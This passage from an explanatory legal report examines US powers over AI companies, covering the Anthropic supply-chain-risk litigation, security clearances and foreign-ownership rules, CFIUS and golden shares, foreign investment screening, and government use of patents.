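At the May argument, two of the judges were openly sympathetic to the government. Katsas worried that a model is unpredictable and "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", while Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that both also questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth. But Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

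Katsas and Rao formed the D.C. Circuit majority in September, and Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 Act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. The majority accepted the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a risk the Act covers. The majority drew the department's reasons largely from a memorandum by Michael, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

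The wording of section 4713, from the 2018 Act, gave the government an advantage. Section 3252 requires a risk from an "adversary", a label that is hard to apply to an American company that Hegseth had just praised. Section 4713 requires only that "any person" might sabotage, manipulate or otherwise interfere with a product. A supplier that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks could be said to manipulate it, even if it does this openly and for good reasons.

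Anthropic can answer that "manipulate" should mean something hostile because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that the Act's legislative history points to different threats. That criticism will persuade some judges more than others, since many give a statute's text much more weight than its history.

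The majority's acceptance of the urgent route is harder to defend. Section 4713 would normally have given Anthropic 30 days to respond. The Pentagon had been negotiating with the company for months, allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, and expected Anthropic to keep providing the model in the meantime. A temporary halt to new installations while Anthropic prepared its reply would have dealt with any government concern that contractors were building Claude into more systems every week.

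#### The request for a rehearing

In its October petition, Anthropic argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) adds that the company objected to the lack of notice and pointed to the conflict with Lin's judgment. The conflict is partial, because Lin was interpreting a different definition.

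Morse predicts a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 the full D.C. Circuit reversed panels that had sided with the executive. When he wrote on 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. If it agrees to, it will normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion will remain in force unless the judges also suspend it.

### What the designation cost, and who kept buying

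Anthropic's total losses are unclear. The company forecast that, if the boycott continued, the full set of measures would cost it between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. Lin's injunction stopped the boycott after about five weeks.

Other companies were hurt too. Trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Contractors had used Claude to help write software they sold to the government, and nobody had told them whether that software counted as an Anthropic product. Some had to re-engineer what they sold to the Pentagon. Law firms warned clients to review their dealings with Anthropic, so Hegseth's post affected companies the Pentagon never contacted.

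The exclusion under section 4713 is narrower. It stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained after the April order, but not on their other work. A large contractor may still find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to use one model for defence work and another for everything else, so Anthropic can lose sales that the law does not forbid.

Civilian agencies reacted to Trump's ban at different speeds. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. Five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, took only interim steps.

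Within two months, parts of the government were using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. The company had announced it on 7 April, offering it for defensive cybersecurity, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the NSA began using the model at around the same time. The White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it too.

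The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just told two courts that Anthropic was too dangerous to have in its systems. The department could argue that finding software flaws is different from supporting combat, and that a careful agency can manage the risk. But it would then be conceding that a milder measure than exclusion was available, at least for some work.

### Why one designation outlasted the August judgment

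Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and permanently stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, but she had no jurisdiction over the section 4713 exclusion. After her judgment, a contractor could use Claude for private customers and civilian agencies but still not for the Pentagon.

Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported on 3 September that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. A day after Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, commented publicly on the company, Michael insisted that the designation still applied. A contractor following the news could easily have misjudged what it was allowed to do.

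The government's April appeal to the Ninth Circuit has not settled anything. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and Lin's final judgment has since replaced the injunction under appeal. Unless a higher court reverses that judgment, officials cannot revive the boycott or the government-wide ban.

If the September ruling stands, an agency head who wants to exclude an AI firm will have good reason to choose section 4713, which has the wider definition, an urgent procedure and a favourable precedent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. An AI company that wants to limit how the military uses its models now has to consider that the Pentagon may treat those limits as a security problem.

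## Granting and withdrawing security clearances

The Pentagon can keep a firm out of classified work without designating it a supply-chain risk. A company may not hold classified information or contracts without a facility clearance, and the employees who handle the information need personal clearances too. An AI firm without either can still sell to the public and to civilian agencies, and a contractor that already has a clearance can run the firm's model on classified systems. But the firm's engineers cannot see what the military is doing with the model, which makes it harder for them to fix or adapt it.

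### How a firm gets a facility clearance

The rules for clearing firms are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the firm, which cannot apply for itself, and show that it needs classified information for a particular piece of work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then reviews the firm for the Pentagon.

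The firm must name a senior management official, normally the chief executive, as well as a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the firm must request background investigations of all three and of any other key managers DCSA selects. The board can formally bar other directors from classified information instead of having them cleared, but it cannot do this for the chief executive.

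The firm also reports its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, a questionnaire that covers foreign holdings of 5% or more, directors who are not US citizens, foreign debts and foreign revenue.

DCSA does not publish how long this process takes. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide for a job board, that the agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. A firm has 20 days to submit its forms.

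The processing times for the executives' own clearances give a better idea of the wait. DCSA takes an average of 243 days to process a Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, including 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision. For Secret clearances, those two stages take 59 and 117 days. The government-wide figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) are lower, at 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret in late 2025, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. All these figures call for some caution, because a 2023 review cited by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that several of the seven intelligence organisations it covered had not accurately recorded their processing times.

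### What foreign investors have to give up

DCSA will not clear a firm under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) until the firm reduces the risk. Cohen Seglias' *DoD Proposes Rule Expanding FOCI Review and Mitigation to Unclassified Contracts* quotes the official definition, which covers a foreign interest with power over the company's management or operations "whether or not exercised", so a foreign investor who has never interfered can still put a firm under FOCI.

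The remedy depends mainly on how much power the investor has:

| Remedy | When DCSA normally uses it | What the foreign investor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot elect or appoint a director | Access to classified information, but no votes |
| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a board seat but does not control the firm | Some freedom to deal privately with the firm. At least one government-approved outside director joins the board |
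| Special security agreement | The investor effectively controls the firm | Its control of the board, because outside directors must outnumber its representatives |
| Proxy agreement | The investor controls the firm, and the work is too sensitive for a milder remedy | Nearly all its votes, which cleared US citizens cast for it |
| Voting trust | The same | Its votes and legal title to its shares, which pass to cleared US trustees |

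Even under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the investor keeps its share of the profits. It can also keep a say in a few basic decisions, such as selling the company or filing for bankruptcy.

A special security agreement leaves the investor with more influence, so the government restricts the firm's access to the most sensitive categories of information. The agency that controls the information must first approve access to some of these categories, including intelligence sources and nuclear weapons data. The Information Security Oversight Office has reduced delays by letting a firm start work with one category while it waits for approval of another.

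#### A Gulf fund and a foreign-born founder

Suppose Northgate, the invented AI firm from the DPA example, wants a Top Secret facility clearance. A Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund owns 8% of Northgate's shares, and a co-founder born abroad sits on its board.

Northgate must report the fund because its 8% stake is above the 5% threshold. If the fund has no board seat and too few votes to win one, a board resolution should be enough. The resolution would identify the fund and its shares, and certify that Northgate can keep the fund away from classified information.

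The answer could change with Northgate's voting rules. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all its votes behind one candidate. An investor would then need just over one-thirteenth of the votes, or 7.7%, to be sure of electing one of 12 directors. The fund's 8% would be enough, and DCSA would probably want a security control agreement. On a nine-member board, the fund would need just over 10%. A contract that gave the fund a board seat would have the same effect as electing a director.

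The co-founder can get a clearance if they are a naturalised American, although investigators will ask about foreign relatives, property and any second passport. If they have only a green card, they cannot get one. Northgate could then keep them on the board, formally excluded from classified matters, but could not make them chief executive.

A green-card holder is also a foreign interest under the FOCI rules, even though export law treats permanent residents like citizens. If the co-founder held special shares carrying 30% of the votes, DCSA might worry more about the co-founder than about the fund.

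Northgate's executives would probably need about nine months to get their clearances if they submitted their requests on day 20 and waited the average time. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, might examine the fund's stake separately.

### Extending the checks to unclassified contracts

Section 847 of the fiscal 2020 defence act required the Pentagon to check foreign ownership on larger unclassified contracts too. More than six years later, on 7 May 2026, the department proposed a rule to implement that requirement. Contractors and subcontractors with covered contracts above $5 million would have to disclose their foreign ties and, if DCSA found a risk, accept remedies as a condition of the award. The law firm alert *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026) cites the official estimate that the rule would affect up to 37,740 companies.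 Pillsbury, another law firm, calls this a nearly 20-fold expansion.

Many AI firms might be exempt from the rule, because it generally excludes commercial products and services. An ordinary chatbot subscription would probably qualify, while a model built for military planning might not. But King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts* points out that a designated senior Pentagon official could still apply the rule to a commercial product. This would give the Pentagon some discretion over which AI companies have to disclose their shareholders.

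Public comments on the proposal were due by 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Proposes Implementing Rule for FOCI Review Expansion for Unclassified Contracts* (2026). Firms do not have to comply until the department publishes a final version.

### How quickly a clearance can go

An agency can suspend an employee's access to classified information the same day a concern arises, before it has established the facts. Executive orders normally require the agency to give the employee written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal before it revokes the clearance for good. The employee cannot do classified work during the suspension, and the firm may have to take them off the contract.

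If the government suspended a chief executive's clearance, the firm would have to appoint someone else as its senior management official or risk losing its facility clearance. A government official who wants to pressure an AI company could therefore start with its founder, whose personal history is likely to provide more grounds for objection than the company's security procedures.

The President can suspend clearances even faster. In February 2025 a lawyer at the law firm Perkins Coie received a clearance after an exhaustive individual review. The next month Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at the firm, including people about to serve as military reserve officers. According to The Texas Lawbook, Paul Clement, who represents WilmerHale in a related case, told the D.C. Circuit that this was unprecedented since the Second World War.

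### What *Egan* leaves to the executive

When someone challenges a clearance decision, the government relies mainly on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and a past drinking problem. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the Navy's reasons. The Court reasoned that granting a clearance means predicting how a person will behave, and that outsiders are badly placed to judge such predictions. It added that nobody has a right to a clearance.

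*Egan* has limits. The Court was interpreting a statute about employment appeals, and it accepted that Congress could provide for more review. The board could still check whether the Navy had followed its own procedures. A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out.

Lower courts still disagree about what kind of barrier *Egan* creates. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reported that the Seventh Circuit called it a "nonjurisdictional limit" in April 2026. On that view, a court has the power to hear the case but may be unable to grant what the employee wants. The court still ruled against the former Homeland Security worker in that case, who alleged that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for a discrimination complaint.

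### The law-firm cases

Trump's 2025 orders against law firms tested *Egan* in a new way, because he suspended clearances by employer. The orders also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and made government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms. Some firms made deals with the administration. Four sued, and all four won in the federal district court in Washington. Perkins Coie won on 2 May 2025. Jenner & Block won on 23 May, WilmerHale on 27 May and Susman Godfrey on 27 June (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

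Howell (2025) wrote in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that no American president had issued orders like these before. Trump's statements helped the firms show why he had acted. In the WilmerHale ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted him calling Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election a "witch hunt". Mueller had worked at WilmerHale before and after leading the investigation.

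Mark Zaid's case is a clearer test because it concerns only a clearance. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Judge Amir Ali granted a preliminary injunction on 23 December. He wrote that the government had cancelled Zaid's clearance "without any of the process that is afforded to others" to punish him for representing his clients (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

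The government said it would obey the court but might revoke the clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. A lawyer or engineer who wins this kind of case may therefore keep the clearance only until an agency opens an ordinary review. That review would at least have to assess the person individually, but under *Egan* its result would be much harder to challenge in court than the first revocation.

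#### The appeals

On 2 March 2026, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop the law-firm appeals. It then changed its mind, and the court let it continue (Washington Examiner, *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*). Judges Sri Srinivasan, Cornelia Pillard and Neomi Rao heard the firms' cases and Zaid's on 14 May.

Government lawyer Abhishek Kambli argued that courts cannot review clearance decisions. Pillard asked about a president who refused clearances to lawyers at firms that represented Catholics, Black people or Asian Americans. Kambli replied that courts could not review even that, and compared the clearance power to the President's clemency power. ABA Journal's *Appeals court shows some skepticism of Trump's effort to punish law firms* reports that the department had signalled it would accept a partial victory that restored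 some sanctions and left others blocked.

In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, James Pearce of the Washington Litigation Group said the clearance suspensions were the part of the orders most likely to survive, though he thought the panel was unlikely to side with the government overall. Judge Rao questioned whether precedent lets the court decide the clearance dispute. She later joined the majority that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

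Observers expected a decision within weeks of the argument, but in June the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) still listed the case as undecided.

The law firms have the better argument on the mass suspensions. *Egan* protects a judgment about whether a particular person can keep secrets, and Trump could hardly have made that judgment about every lawyer at four firms. But the government can cite *Lee v. Garland*, a 2024 D.C. Circuit decision against an FBI agent who had lost his clearance, which a three-judge panel of that court cannot overrule.

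The firms' victories would help an AI company if a president suspended the clearances of its whole laboratory after its chief executive had criticised him. They would do little for a company that DCSA refused a clearance over a sovereign fund's voting rights, because *Egan* leaves that kind of security judgment to officials.

### Vetting everyone at a frontier lab

Clearances protect the government's secrets. Most people who could steal a model's weights never see those secrets, so no clearance rule applies to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that frontier labs would eventually need security clearances and intense vetting for their research staff. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government must treat the labs' security as a national responsibility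 instead of leaving it to private business decisions.

The case for government vetting is that a lab cannot vet applicants well alone. An employer can call references and check criminal records, but it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign spy agency. It also risks a discrimination suit if it turns away engineers because they come from China. Federal employment law makes an exception for jobs with security requirements under a statute or executive order, so an official vetting programme would give the lab legal protection as well as information.

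Using the existing clearance system would have serious drawbacks. Non-citizens could not qualify, and frontier labs depend heavily on researchers from abroad. A Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average, and a new model can be out of date by then. Vetting also misses people. Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow, and Edward Snowden both held Top Secret clearances. Limiting how many employees can copy the model weights and requiring two people to approve any transfer would stop even a thief with a clean record.

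Vetting would also give officials a new way to pressure a lab. If every researcher needed a clearance, an administration in dispute with the company could stop its research by suspending those clearances, and under *Egan* most of the researchers could not contest the reasons in court. The law-firm orders suggest that this is a realistic risk.

Congress could require a lighter check than a security clearance. Since 2002, federal law has required the FBI to check people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The statute sets the grounds for exclusion, including serious criminal convictions and, for foreigners who are not permanent residents, citizenship of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism. A similar check for employees with access to model weights would let most foreign researchers stay and leave officials less room to punish a lab they disliked.

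Without a new law, the government's options are narrower. It can offer vetting to labs that want it, as Trump's June memorandum suggested, or require it in contracts that firms can refuse. Commerce could also make vetting a condition of a deemed-export licence, but that would cover only foreign staff.

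## Controlling who may own an AI firm

The foreign-ownership rules for facility clearances affect only firms that want classified work. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can also act when a foreigner is buying into a firm that has never sold anything to the government. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, which includes eight other departments and offices. The committee can attach conditions to an investment, and the President can block the investment or order the buyer to sell. These powers come from section 721 of the DPA, which does not expire when Title I does.

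### Which stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS has jurisdiction over any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. An investor can have control without owning most of the shares, for example through a right to veto major decisions. CFIUS also reviews some smaller investments in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A smaller stake in one of these sensitive businesses counts if it gives the investor:

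- technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there or the right to nominate a director; or
- a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

An investor who gets a small stake and none of these rights is normally outside the committee's reach.

Whether a frontier model is a critical technology depends largely on the export-control lists, and Commerce has had no working export control on model weights since the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. A firm with a popular chatbot probably qualifies anyway because of the personal data it holds. The rules cover health information on more than a million people, and users tell chatbots a lot about their health.

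Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file at least 30 days before closing if:

- a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor, which is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business; or
- the business makes a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor.

A party that fails to make a mandatory filing can be fined $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Northgate, the invented AI firm that is 8% owned by a Gulf fund, would not have to file under the government-ownership rule. CFIUS could still review the stake if it came with a board seat, and the fund would have to file before raising its share of the votes to 25%.

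### From filing to forced sale

The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A full notice can go through three stages:

- **Review:** CFIUS has 45 days from the first business day after Treasury staff circulate a complete notice. CFIUS gives the parties three business days to answer its questions.
- **Investigation:** If concerns remain, it has another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
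- **Decision by the President:** If CFIUS refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to announce a decision.

These periods total 105 days, or 120 with the extension. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* tells investors to expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a deal, including preparation. Companies can also withdraw a notice with the committee's permission and file again, which restarts the review periods.

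If CFIUS finds a risk that other laws cannot adequately address, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement or impose conditions. It might bar the investor's staff from accessing source code or insist on approving directors. It can also suspend a deal during the review, but only the President can prohibit one. To do so, he must find that there is credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security, and that other laws, apart from IEEPA, do not give him adequate power to deal with the threat.

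Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* explains that CFIUS can review a deal that nobody has filed, even after the deal has closed. In January 2026 Trump gave HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, 180 days to sell a chip business it had bought from the American company Emcore in 2024. The business had cost only about $3 million, so even small deals can come under review. CFIUS normally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared, which is the main reason to file voluntarily.

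AI chip companies have lost or limited foreign investors because of CFIUS. In 2023, CFIUS reportedly made a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a start-up backed by Sam Altman. Cerebras delayed its stock market listing in 2024 while CFIUS examined an investment by G42, the Abu Dhabi company that is now OpenAI's data-centre partner. After G42 agreed to take non-voting shares, Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

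### Why foreign money matters

CFIUS has no jurisdiction over a frontier firm that has no foreign investor. It cannot force American founders to sell, and a firm's release of a dangerous model or refusal of a military contract does not give it grounds to act. The US government can use CFIUS against an AI firm only if the firm takes foreign investment or has an earlier foreign stake that the committee never cleared.

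Frontier firms often take foreign money because computing power costs so much. In July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. In February 2026, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic. MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi, was among the co-leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026).

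Foreign investors now have stakes in several leading US AI companies:

- **Anthropic:** When it raised another $65 billion in May, Anthropic (2026) named GIC, MGX and the Singaporean state investor Temasek among its backers, along with the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. It did not give the size of their stakes. TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, bought shares in November.
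- **OpenAI:** The Japanese investor SoftBank expected to own about 13% after agreeing in February to invest another $30 billion. MGX has a smaller stake.
- **SpaceX:** Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and MGX invested in xAI before SpaceX acquired it.

The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026) reported in June that some companies were excluding Chinese investors from stock market listings. When companies screen their own investors, CFIUS has fewer stakes to examine.

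Anthropic's May announcement does not mention a CFIUS review or condition. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because the law bars the committee from publishing what companies file, and the committee will not confirm that a filing exists.

Anthropic's voting rules also limit what a foreign shareholder could control. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that one share, held by the seven co-founders' company, carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. A separate trust elects the other four. A foreign investor could therefore buy every ordinary share and still not be able to elect a director. TSMC Partners' shares have no vote on general matters. But CFIUS could have jurisdiction over a non-voting stake if the stake gave the investor Anthropic's private technical information.

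The November listing and a private share sale brought Anthropic about $117 billion, which makes it easier to turn down an investor whose money would bring a CFIUS review. But the company has also committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. If it needs more foreign capital to pay for that, CFIUS could regain some leverage.

### What a court can review

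The leading case on CFIUS arose in 2012, when Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon without first seeking CFIUS review. The committee ordered Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the President's findings or his decision to block a deal, and the government argued that this ruled out Ralls's lawsuit entirely.

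The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014). Judge Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case 12 years later, wrote that Ralls owned the projects under state law, so the government could not take them away without due process. Ralls had not given up that right by failing to file before the purchase. According to *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), the government had to notify Ralls of the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not review Obama's judgment that the purchase threatened national security. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

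Under *Ralls*, an investor gets a chance to correct mistakes, but the President can hear the reply and still make the same decision. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted that the ruling does not require CFIUS to share classified evidence. If officials suspected that a fund was passing an AI firm's secrets to Chinese intelligence, most of their evidence would probably be classified.

Since 2018, only the D.C. Circuit has been able to hear challenges to decisions under section 721. Nippon Steel and US Steel sued there in January 2025 after President Biden blocked their merger. They argued that Biden had decided for political reasons before CFIUS finished its work. That argument would have tested how far *Ralls* protects a company from a biased process, but the court never ruled on it because Trump reopened the review and approved the deal.

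### Approval in exchange for a golden share

The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion. CFIUS received notice of the deal in March 2024 and took 284 days to refer it to Biden, far longer than the normal timetable. Biden blocked the deal on 3 January 2025.

Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the deal on 13 June, provided the companies signed a national security agreement. In the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, he repeated the findings about the threat that Biden had used to block the deal, but added that conditions could adequately reduce the threat.

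Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, describe the terms. Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, and US Steel must have an American chief executive and a mostly American board. US Steel also gave the government a "golden share", which carries special powers over company decisions. It lets the government block:

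- cuts to the promised investment;
- a change to US Steel's name or headquarters;
- a move of its legal home out of the United States;
- the transfer of production or jobs abroad;
- major purchases of competing US businesses;
- certain decisions on closing or idling American plants, on trade and labour, and on buying supplies abroad.

The golden share also lets the government appoint and remove one independent director. It pays no dividends and carries no other votes.

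Spotlight PA (2025) found that the company's charter gives the vetoes to Donald Trump by name while he is President, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other President. The White House insisted that the share belongs to whoever is President. In a November 2025 letter, Trump chose William Kimmitt, a Commerce official, to exercise the powers for him, and used his right to appoint a director.

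In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, then reversed its decision. The White House told Transport Topics (2025) that it had intervened by threatening to use the golden share. Officials can therefore influence a company by threatening a veto, without formally using it.

If a frontier firm needed approval for a foreign investment, the government could ask for a similar share, perhaps with the power to veto the transfer of model weights abroad or a sale to a foreign competitor. Section 721 lets CFIUS impose conditions only for risks that arise from the deal, so a demand to drop limits on military use would be hard to justify if those limits had nothing to do with the investor. But a firm that accepted the demand to secure the investment would have little reason to sue.

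Friedman and colleagues were unsure whether other deals would involve golden shares. The government can also take equity in a company when no foreign buyer is involved, as it did with Intel, but in that case it cannot withhold CFIUS approval.

### American investment in Chinese AI

CFIUS covers foreign investment in the United States. The fiscal 2026 defence act, which Trump signed in December 2025, added separate rules to the DPA for American investment in China and several other countries. These rules build on a Treasury programme that took effect in January 2025.

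The Treasury programme bars Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the model is trained mainly on biological data. Americans must report investments in some developers of smaller models. The 2025 law gives Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations.

An American frontier firm therefore cannot buy part of a leading Chinese lab or set up a joint venture in China to train a model of that size. The rules restrict what the firm can invest in but give the government no say over who owns it.

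H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the DPA, would make the investment rules Title IV of a reorganised Act, according to the contents list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). CFIUS would keep its powers even if the bill failed, because section 721 is permanent. CFIUS's procedures may change sooner, because in 2026 Treasury proposed a Known Investor Program that may streamline them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*.

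### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers intervene in acquisitions by British buyers as well as foreign ones. In 2022, for example, they imposed conditions when Epiris, a British private equity firm, bought the radio maker Sepura. Canada and the EU review only investments by foreign investors.

| | Britain | Canada | European Union |
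|---|---|---|---|
| Whose investments | Anyone's | Non-Canadians' | Non-EU investors', even through an EU subsidiary |
| AI | Buyers must notify stakes above 25% in firms developing certain kinds of AI | The government can review a stake of any size in any sector | The revised regulation makes every member state screen investments in AI |
| Time limit | 30 working days, then 30 more, with a possible extension of 45 | About 200 days in all, or longer if the investor agrees | Depends on the member state |

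Britain's AI category for mandatory notification covers firms that develop AI to identify or track people, objects or events, or for advanced robotics or cyber security. A firm that makes a general chatbot may fall outside it, but ministers can still call in a non-notifiable deal for review, normally up to five years after it closes. If a buyer completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is void. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Newport, Wales. The American company Vishay bought the factory in 2024 for $177 million.

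The Act covers some purchases and licences of technology as well as shares. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could probably review a licence to copy a firm's model weights in the same way. But they can review only acquisitions, and only those that took place after 11 November 2020, so they cannot review Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI lab DeepMind.

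The Investment Canada Act lets the government block an investment, attach conditions to it or order an investor to leave. Since 2024 ministers have also been able to impose temporary conditions during a review. In June 2025 the government ordered Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, to stop operating in Canada. Hikvision challenged the order in court.

EU negotiators agreed on the revised regulation on screening foreign investment in December 2025, and it applies 18 months after it enters into force. It requires every member state to have a screening system and sets a minimum list of sectors to screen, including AI and semiconductors. The member state still makes the final decision, though the European Commission and other governments can comment.

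The revised regulation also covers foreign investors who buy through a company inside the EU. The German government had already blocked such a purchase in 2022, when the chipmaker Elmos tried to sell its Dortmund factory to Silex, a Swedish company with a Chinese parent. Elmos later sold the factory to Littelfuse, an American company.

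## Taking patents, trade secrets and model weights

CFIUS can make an investor give up shares in an AI firm, but it cannot get the government a copy of what the firm has built. To use a frontier firm's technology without its consent, officials need a law that covers the particular asset. The most useful one covers patents and copyrights, which protect only a small part of what a frontier firm knows.

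### What a frontier firm owns

Musser (2026) writes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secrets are often the only legal protection for an AI company's technology. The research group LawAI defines a trade secret as information that a company has kept from its competitors and that is valuable because they do not have it. Model weights, training data and technical know-how can qualify. The protection ends if the secret becomes public.

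A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for about 20 years in return for publishing how the invention works. It must cover something specific rather than an abstract idea, which excludes much of what makes frontier models better, such as well-chosen data, more computing power and good management.

Copyright protects the code that a firm's engineers write. It probably does not protect the weights, because a mathematical process produces them and copyright requires a human author. Whether the weights contain copies of the books and articles used in training is a separate question. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) criticises the Copyright Office for declaring, without citing a case, that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy. If the Office is right, authors have a better claim against AI firms, but that would not give the firms copyright in the weights.

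### Using a patent without permission

Section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code (*Patent and copyright cases*) in effect lets the government use any patented invention and pay for it later. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an injunction. The same protection covers contractors working for the government with its authorization or consent, which agencies often give through a standard contract clause. No official has to make a finding, warn the owner or try to buy a licence first.

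Suppose Northgate, the fictional AI firm, had patented a faster way to train models. The Pentagon could hire one of Northgate's competitors to train a military model that way, and Northgate could not sue the competitor for it. Northgate could still sue if the competitor used the method in its commercial products.

The power also works as a threat. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to buy generic versions of Bayer's patented antibiotic Cipro. Bayer then cut its price to the government by nearly half.

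Section 1498 also applies to copyright, so a contractor could copy Northgate's code for government work. But the section does not require a firm to hand over files, and a frontier firm's code and weights are on its own servers, unlike patents, which anyone can read. The section also does not mention trade secrets.

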